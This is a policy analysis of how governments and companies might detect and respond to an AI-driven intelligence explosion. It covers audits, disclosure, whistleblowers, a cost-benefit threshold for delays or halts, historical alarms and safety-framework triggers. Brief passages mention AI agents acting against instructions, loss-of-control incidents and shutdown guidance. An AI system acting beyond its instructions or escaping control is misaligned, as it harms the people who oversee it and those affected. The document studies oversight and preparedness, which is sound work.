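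*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a fuller system. Auditors would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, how it allocates computing power and how it makes safety decisions. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive unredacted reports. To stop companies shopping around for lenient auditors, the proposal includes standard contracts and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Findings would lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer held, which is important for measures such as research speed that may double within a year.

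Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first level, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, a company determined to hide an acceleration might succeed even with evaluators on site.

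Besides access, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) requires that evaluation findings influence decisions about development. METR could report publicly that Anthropic's research had sped up, but it could not make the company respond.

### Should the public see the data?

Chan and colleagues propose reporting to governments and outside auditors. Cotra thinks publication would work much better. She doubts that an agency with 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly enough, become confident enough to sound an alarm and then get others to listen. Researchers are also still working out which indicators matter, which calls for open scientific debate.

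Cotra's other reason is that an alarm needs common knowledge, meaning that people know others have seen the same evidence and take it seriously. She compared this to the early response to COVID-19, and to the weeks of public discussion between Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024 and his withdrawal from the presidential race. A small group of officials probably could not have brought about his withdrawal alone. Cotra thinks it would be especially powerful if a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, examined the data and said publicly that he had changed his mind. Rumours at San Francisco parties would not have the same effect on policymakers in Washington, London or Brussels.

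The reaction to METR's November report gives her some support. Rodriguez describes how Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whose capability and efficiency model appeared earlier, checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced. Ryan Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong about how much speed-up to expect in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one unusually large training run had inflated the trend and that the true figure was about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores. Experts could change their minds in public because the report was published, but the redactions kept them from resolving their most important disagreement.

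One reason to keep the evidence confidential is to protect trade secrets, which Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's assessment. Anthropic also says that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors. Both concerns would grow in an intelligence explosion, because careless developers could use the same information to speed up too. Publishing the evidence could also panic financial markets. Bank supervisors keep their examination findings confidential partly because news that a bank is in trouble can start a run on it.

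Companies might also share more information if they trusted the recipient to keep it private. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, which could demand almost any document from any company in the country. Cotra agreed that reporting to government would be better than no reporting. She also considered having a third party combine the companies' figures into an anonymous industry average, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could guess whose figures were whose.

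Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold methods but a weaker one for withholding results. If a rival learned that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, it would still have to work out how, although the news might encourage it to try. AI companies could reasonably publish a few standard indicators on a fixed schedule and show the supporting evidence only to evaluators and officials. Markets would probably also cope better with regular figures than with a sudden leak.

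### Whistleblowers

If a company hides its figures, outsiders may depend on an employee to reveal them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. It also protects staff who report certain serious dangers to the state's attorney general. But according to Kwon and Casper, these protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who works on training methods and notices that each model is arriving faster than the last may not qualify. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but speeding up research is not in itself a breach.

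Embedded evaluators don't yet offer a discreet alternative. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak has since called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Whatever the reasons for them, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

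### Who has a duty to declare an alarm?

Many people could sound an alarm, but none of the laws described here requires anyone to. Officials in California and New York may pass what they receive to other authorities, but don't have to. California's attorney general can sue, and in November he sued OpenAI, citing what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He was responding to things that had already gone wrong. METR, a nonprofit, can publish a warning, but it depends on the companies for access.

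In October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force would be a natural place to send a warning, and its head could take one straight to the president. But the White House accord gives the force no legal power to demand a company's data.

Responsibility for raising an alarm is clearer in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one. Neither the American state laws nor the EU's rules give anyone the job of reporting a possible intelligence explosion or declaring one. The decision to warn others therefore rests mainly with the companies that hold the evidence, and they may expect an alarm to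 bring limits on their own research.

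## How costly a response does a weak signal justify?

People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous. A warning of an intelligence explosion can justify action for the same reason, long before anyone is sure that one is coming. But some responses would cost a hundred times as much as others, and some may be too expensive to justify with only a weak signal. A society therefore needs a way to tell which responses are worth the cost while the signal is still weak.

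### A threshold for action

Let p be the probability that an explosion is coming, and L the loss it would cause if nobody responded. Let C be the cost of an action, and e the fraction of the loss that the action would avert. Society pays C whether or not the explosion comes but benefits only if it does, so the average benefit is p × e × L. The action is worth taking when this benefit exceeds C, which happens when p is above a threshold p*:

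p* = C / (e × L)

Meteorologists use a version of this rule to decide, for example, whether a frost forecast justifies salting a town's roads. For AI, L may be the hardest quantity to agree on, because it averages over everything an explosion might bring, including cures and cheap energy. Someone who expects mostly benefits would set L low or even below zero, and would see no reason to delay.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose L is 1,000 units. A short delay, such as a few extra weeks of testing before a company uses a new model in its own research, costs 1 unit and averts 5% of the loss. Its threshold is 1 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 2%. A long halt, with no training of more capable models for several years, costs 100 units and averts 30% of the loss, so its threshold is 33%.

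Suppose that before any signal appears, the probability of an explosion is 5%. A signal then arrives that would appear 80% of the time if an explosion were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. Imagine 1,000 societies in this position. An explosion is coming in 50 of them, and 40 of those see the signal. Of the other 950, 190 see it too. An explosion is coming in 40 of the 230 societies that see the signal, or about 17%. A second, independent signal of the same quality would appear in 32 of the 40 and 38 of the 190, so the probability for a society that sees both signals is about 46%.

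| Evidence | Probability of an explosion | Short delay, benefit minus cost | Long halt, benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for a signal, found none | 1.3% | −0.4 | −96 |
| Have not looked | 5% | 1.5 | −85 |
| One signal | 17% | 7.7 | −48 |
| Two independent signals | 46% | 22 | 37 |

One weak signal justifies the delay but not the halt. The delay was already worthwhile at 5%, before anyone had looked for a signal, and would have stopped being worthwhile only if a search had found nothing. A good monitoring system therefore also helps people who dislike delays, because it can show when precautions are unnecessary.

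Even above its threshold, the halt can be a worse choice than the short delay. At 35%, the halt's average net benefit is 5 units, while the short delay's is 16.5. The halt becomes better than the delay only at about 40%.

### Why two signals may count as one

The rise to 46% depends on the two signals being independent, meaning that if no explosion were coming, seeing the first would not make the second more likely. Signals of AI progress rarely meet this condition. A single good model can raise benchmark scores, time horizons, the share of AI-written code and staff's estimates of their own productivity within a few weeks. The 2024 acceleration owed little to AI research automation, yet it showed up in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. Treating those as two separate warnings would have meant counting one false alarm twice.

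Suppose that after the first signal appears, the second follows 90% of the time if an explosion is coming and 70% of the time if it is not. The second signal raises the probability from 17% to only about 21%, well below the probability needed to justify the halt. Ten more indicators that depend on the same model might add very little. A speed-up at a second company that used different training methods would add more, because one lucky discovery would be less likely to explain both speed-ups.

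The 80% and the 20% are both uncertain. Researchers can check the 20% against how often a signal has appeared in years without an explosion. The near-doubling of the pace in 2024 suggests that the 20% should be higher for some indicators. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the 80% has to come from theory. This uncertainty is one reason why there is no agreed probability of an explosion given present evidence, which lies somewhere between weak and strong.

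### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be the better choice when better evidence is on its way. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of building on wild land to show that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take a step they cannot undo. In the worked example, a government that imposes the long halt after one signal loses 48 units on average. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that a second independent signal appears, and the halt is then worth 37 units. Otherwise the government does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about 11 units on average, 59 more than acting at once.

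This reasoning applies much less to actions that are easy to reverse. A company that holds a model back for three weeks loses only that time and can use the model afterwards. A halt of several years is harder to reverse, because by then research teams have broken up, data centres have found other customers, and a legislature has to agree to lift the ban.

An intelligence explosion would be hard to reverse too, because nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build the system or be sure of deleting every copy. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if some of its harm would be irreversible (cited in Charles Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023). Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about both halting and carrying on.

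*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), models how tests could guide a decision of this kind. In one of its models, a developer has a system that might cause a catastrophe if widely used. The probability could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. The developer runs a series of tests while making the system safer, and the chance of failing each test equals the system's true risk at that moment. Ignoring safety improvements, one pass would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which on average does better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

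### The "no fire alarm" argument

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if it arrives in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it won't. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm's main use is to remove this fear. An alarm is weaker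 evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He expects AI to produce only warning signs that experts can always explain away. His historical examples are people who failed to foresee their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. People further from the work were even less likely to foresee these inventions. A reader who commented on the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, because even just before the final roll, a player still expects to need 20 more.

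Parts of Yudkowsky's essay are out of date. Outsiders can measure signs that AI research is being automated, and METR's November assessment changed some experts' minds. But experts still disagreed about the size of the speed-up, which is the kind of dispute over ambiguous evidence that he predicted.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI. A page on the book's website, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, argues that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's and otherwise very similar, so an observer comparing the two could not have guessed that only one species would walk on the moon. AI might cross a similar threshold inside a laboratory without an earlier accident to alert anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will have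 to act before they are certain.

This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but the decision rule doesn't require certainty. It justifies the short delay once the probability reaches 2% and the long halt once it reaches 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt now because they also believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. A reader who accepts their point about hidden thresholds but puts the danger at 5% has reason to take modest precautions early, but would need another reason to support a halt.

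The argument from Chan and colleagues does show that e can fall while people wait, because the window for action may close once an explosion begins. In the worked example, suppose that by the time the second signal appears, a halt would avert only 20% of the loss instead of 30%. The threshold for a halt has then risen from 33% to 50%, while the probability has risen only to 46%. The government waited until the probability passed the original threshold, but that is no longer enough to justify a halt.

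This doesn't justify imposing the halt after the first signal, when it would still have lost 48 units on average. But any action that loses little and keeps a later halt effective becomes more valuable. If the short delay preserved the halt's full effect until the second signal, it would be worth up to 11 units on top of its own benefit.

### When the possible loss is enormous

The rule seems to break down if L is large enough. If L is 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold for the long halt falls to 0.03%, and hardly anyone could rule out an explosion with that much confidence. People who count the loss of all future generations can reach much larger values, which make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that by this reasoning governments should reduce the risk of catastrophe even if people alive today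 must make extreme sacrifices, which makes it useless as a guide for a democracy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives an example of an ordinary analysis. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. A simple version of Jones's formula multiplies three numbers that resemble e, p and L. If spending 1% more on safety cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 1.8%, so a country should spend close to 2% of its income on reducing the risk, even without counting future generations.

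In most of the scenarios Jones tried, spending at least 1% of national income a year was justified. The exceptions combined a low risk with safety measures that did little. With his central figures for everything else, the best level of spending in his equation is zero when the risk is below about 0.25%. Doing nothing can therefore be the best response, but only if L is finite. Jones's results are about spending to reduce risk while AI development continues, so they don't directly support a halt.

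A second reply, which applies however large L is, is that an action can increase the risk it was meant to reduce. In that case e is negative, and a larger L makes the action worse. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do this. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to accept another one later. Chan and colleagues add that a government could misuse its powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

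The sign of e can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose that a halt either holds worldwide and averts 30% of the loss, or drives the work to a less careful developer and adds 30%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, e is zero and the halt isn't justified however large L is. If the halt has a 60% chance of holding, e is 6%, and with an L of 1,000 the halt would not be worth its cost even if an explosion were certain. With an 80% chance of holding, the halt is worth its cost if the probability of an explosion is above 56%. Better ways to check that everyone has stopped can therefore strengthen the case for a halt as much as better evidence of an explosion.

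A small delay can backfire in fewer ways. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to give up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a rival catches up. He also notes that current leads are only a few months.

### The people whom delay would harm

Part of C is easy to overlook because it consists of things that fail to happen, such as cures. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from illnesses that much better medicine might cure. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where refusing the operation is not safe either. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would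 then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone was below 97%.

That comparison allows only two choices, developing superintelligence now or never. A delay would lose far fewer lives than never developing it. At the present rate, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A three-week delay would need to lower it by about 0.04 points.

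Bostrom also gives a formula for the best length of time to wait when safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. It produces the following results.

| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 7.1 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
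| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

With a starting risk of 20%, a long wait makes sense only if safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Long waits can also make sense when the starting risk is very high.

But these waits are probably too short. Bostrom's model gives people 40 more years on average by having one in 40 die each year from the start. In reality only about one in 130 does, because most people alive today are not old. Putting the real death rate into the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. That rate will rise as people now alive age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the right wait is somewhere between eight months and 11 years. People will die during any delay, but the model's constant death rate exaggerates how many will die in the next few years.

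Jones's earlier work treats the lives and the income lost through delay separately. In one model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction, a figure he chose only for illustration. If people value every doubling of income equally, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start the AI.

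In a second model, people face the extinction risk only once, at the outset. Under the more cautious assumption about income, they should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for unlimited wealth. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units, while extra money matters less as people get richer. The strongest argument against delay is therefore medical, and it is weaker if narrower AI tools can deliver many of the same cures while the most dangerous research is delayed.

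In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones did not include the option of pausing to make AI safer. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the paper to include that option. He also added economic growth from sources other than AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and in a note to an online copy he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Counting future people would usually favour more caution, because they would lose everything to extinction and very little to a few years' delay. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65, so the interests of people now alive do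 not all favour speed.

Bostrom summarises his results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before putting it to full use, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the system to study. If he is right, a long pause in response to a weak signal would use up patience and political support that would achieve more later. In a fast explosion, however, the chance to pause later might last only weeks, and a society that had never practised stopping might miss it.

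### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists linked to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that about 200 others at the base had caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. There was roughly one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations.

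Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg examined the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a report for the US health secretary. They found that most of the scientists who advised the government had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but had never compared their estimates.

On those figures, vaccination may well have passed the rule's test. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed roughly 100,000 Americans. A 2% chance of a similar pandemic means 2,000 deaths on average. A vaccine that prevented half of them would have saved 1,000 people on average, far more than the few dozen who died with Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. So a drastic response to a weak signal can look sensible when the only alternative is doing nothing.

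Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized the government for deciding more than it needed to. Manufacturers had to start in the spring to have vaccine ready by the autumn, but the government did not have to decide then to vaccinate the whole country. It could have ordered the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether a second outbreak occurred. None did, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, which was evidence against a pandemic. Separating the decision to prepare from the decision to act would have kept most of the protection at a fraction of the cost. It would also have required officials to say in advance what would make them change course, and Neustadt and Fineberg found that officials had not planned for this.

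### COVID-19 in early 2020

Governments made the opposite mistake with COVID-19, responding late to a much stronger signal. By the end of January 2020, China had confirmed that the new coronavirus spread between people and had closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most European countries and American states did not impose broad restrictions until the middle or end of March. In the United States, the first official test kits were faulty, so for much of February officials could not tell how far the virus had spread.

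Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University later used a model to estimate that starting American restrictions one week earlier would have prevented more than 30,000 deaths by early May, about half of the total. The estimate assumes that people would have obeyed just as well in early March, when fewer of them had seen the danger for themselves. Even so, it shows how quickly e falls when a threat doubles every few days. A week of restrictions cost about as much in late March as it would have in early March, but achieved less.

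In the first days of January, when the only evidence was a report of unexplained pneumonia, the rule would have supported making more tests and ordering protective equipment, which are cheap and useful in any epidemic, but not closing schools across Europe. Some scientists did act at that stage. Moderna began designing its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January, and the first volunteer received a dose in mid-March.

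Yudkowsky and Soares draw a bleaker lesson from the pandemic in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on their book's website. They expected a pandemic that killed millions to bring tight limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, whether or not such an experiment had caused it. They write that, as of August 2025, this research continued largely unhindered around the world and the subject had become more political. They believe a warning mainly helps people who already have a plan. The COVID-19 vaccines partly support this view, since their designers had already spent years on the underlying technology.

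### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm may also do harm by making people ignore the next one. In the worked example, if an earlier false alarm reduced compliance enough that the long halt averted 24% of the loss instead of 30%, its threshold would rise from 33% to 42%. Bostrom lists this among the risks of calling for a pause, since people who warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come may lose credibility.

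Tornadoes provide the best data, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three quarters of them are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. Residents had probably learned to ignore the warnings.

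Later surveys produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but also that residents had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. Simmons and Sutter's result deserves somewhat more weight because they counted deaths and injuries, while surveys rely on people's own accounts of what they did or would do. But Simmons and Sutter could not directly observe why more people died.

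Both sets of findings may understate the danger for AI. People who heed a tornado warning spend half an hour in a basement, and the warning comes from an agency with no obvious stake in the outcome. A halt would cost companies and investors a great deal, and if no explosion followed, they would have good reason to remind the public of the false alarm. They would have much less to complain about if it had led only to a few weeks' delay.

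Officials can also help by including a probability in their warnings. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions. Someone who publicly gave a 17% chance of an intelligence explosion and asked for a three-week delay would have less to retract if nothing happened than someone who announced that one had begun.

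## What should be prepared while the evidence is still weak?

Preparing is less disruptive than delaying AI research because it lets the research continue. In 1976, it made sense to order the swine flu vaccine early even if it did not make sense to vaccinate everyone. The equivalent for AI is to write the plans, hire the people and build the defences that would be needed if the warning grew stronger, and hold them in reserve.

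Some of this work would be useful even if no explosion came. In the decision rule, C is the cost minus any benefit in ordinary times. If a stockpile of masks pays for itself in the next flu pandemic, its C is zero, and the probability of an explosion hardly affects whether to buy it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, makes a similar case for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

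The costs and times below are rough guesses, based on similar public programmes.

| Measure | Cost | Time needed | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan and yearly drill | A few million dollars a year | Months | Orders within hours instead of weeks |
| Regular interviews with developers' staff, and a hotline | A few million dollars a year | Months | Earlier warning |
| Agreed triggers | Little money, much negotiation | Up to two years | Action without a new debate |
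| Technical staff in government | Tens of millions of dollars a year | One to two years | Independent checks on companies' claims |
| Reusable masks for essential workers | Hundreds of millions of dollars | One to two years | Working hospitals and power plants in a pandemic |
| Standby vaccine factories | Billions of dollars | Three to five years | Earlier doses |
| Repairs to critical software | Billions of dollars | Many years | Less damage from AI-driven attacks |

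### Emergency plans

With an emergency plan, people can settle questions in advance that they would otherwise argue about during the crisis. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* includes two of these questions: who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages fill social media feeds.

The plan for an intelligence explosion would name the official who calls the first meeting. It would list the data that every frontier developer must hand over within, say, 48 hours, such as the pace of algorithmic improvement, the test scores of unreleased models and the amount of compute that AI researchers are using. It would cite the law that authorizes each order, since lawyers who start looking during the crisis may need weeks to find it. Each measure would lapse on a set date unless officials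 renewed it based on new evidence.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through such a crisis for the US government. In its scenario, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest the next will make it ten times as fast. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause, but managers refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Worried employees don't know which official to call. METR's estimate of about a twofold speed-up at Anthropic resembles the stage just before the emergency in this scenario.

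Wasil and colleagues want the government to respond within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion by halting further development of the system, securing its weights, and bringing together AI and national security experts. Securing the weights is urgent because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Over the following weeks to years, the government might take over the most dangerous research and seek a treaty with China. Halting development is drastic, but a tenfold speed-up would be a far stronger signal than any seen so far.

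There has since been progress on several of the ten recommendations by Wasil and colleagues. Outside evaluators now work inside some companies, although on the companies' terms. The Super Intelligence Force could become the recommended coordinating unit. *The Task Force Is Real*, from the personal newsletter The White Rabbit Report, cites a charter obtained by POLITICO that gives the force 120 days to report on subjects including risks, cybersecurity and model standards. But Wasil and colleagues also counted on reporting requirements in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so in that respect the government has less to work with than in 2024.

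The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA have also written the first federal guidance on AI systems that act against instructions, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The guidance's ten voluntary practices include deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, running drills and building ways to shut AI agents down quickly. After an incident, developers should restart their agents only once they have checked that their controls work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in court.

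The guidance covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, but like the state laws' incident rules, it doesn't cover research that goes unusually well. A company could still use the shutdown tools to pause its automated researchers.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The new guidance tells companies to score incident severity but lists severity scores among the areas for future work, so the gap remains 15 months later. The gap matters most in the worst cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. When regaining control is impossible, a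 response plan comes too late, and only earlier investment in resilience can limit what the AI system is able to attack.

Britain has general emergency procedures that ministers could use. They can meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. To use the Act, a minister would have to argue that fast progress inside a company already threatened such damage, which would be difficult with only weak evidence.

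The EU also has a general crisis arrangement, run by the Council of member states, but the EU's code of practice for AI developers is more useful for early warning. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, companies that follow the code must define at least one level of dangerous capability that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass their highest level. Officials could use those estimates to decide which plans to finish first.

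China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. A Chinese standards committee has since issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that current rules mainly address content and security problems, not catastrophes.

International bodies can prepare too, without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

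### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a measurable condition that starts a named action. Setting triggers early lets people decide when to start a plan while they can still discuss it calmly. It also makes it harder to explain the evidence away once action requires larger sacrifices. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposes building international agreements around triggers, using tests of how well AI can speed up AI research and setting commitments for each level of ability.

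Frontier developers already publish triggers in their safety frameworks. The three largest programmes set their thresholds for AI research as follows in 2025.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | AI can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average, fit into one |
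| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | AI surpasses human research scientists, or progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | AI has substantially sped up progress, for example by a factor of two | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

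METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic would roughly meet Anthropic's upper threshold and DeepMind's lower one, allowing for different starting dates. It would be far below OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold pace that lasts for several months. On the 17-month path, progress reaches twice its starting pace after about nine and a half months, five times after about 15, and ten times after about 17. It would therefore reach ten times before anyone could confirm that the fivefold pace had lasted long enough. OpenAI's other condition, an AI system better than human research scientists, could be met much sooner but would be easier to dispute.

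The frameworks also differ in what a company does once it reaches a threshold. OpenAI says in its framework that it will halt further development at the upper threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In theirs, Anthropic and DeepMind mainly called for stronger protection of the model weights and for evidence that the company could manage the risk.

Somebody also has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI, cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which did this work. A company can give the task to other staff, but a trigger is less credible if nobody outside the company knows who is responsible for checking it.

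Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, went further than any of these triggers. In it, the company promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

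The pledge required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds. By 2026, keeping it could have meant losing customers, staff and influence to rivals that had made no such promise. Anthropic later told investors that it had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold but announced no action in response, which shows that a trigger can lose its effect once the promise behind it has weakened.

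A company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals, so lost resolve does not fully explain Anthropic's change of mind. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, and DeepMind's says that the value of its precautions depends on wide adoption. All three companies have therefore left themselves a way out of their commitments when keeping them would most hurt their competitive position. A promise to stop if the others stop would be easier to keep, but someone would have to verify that the others had stopped.

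A law could bind all developers at once. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A legislature that wanted a firmer commitment would have to write the trigger for action into law.

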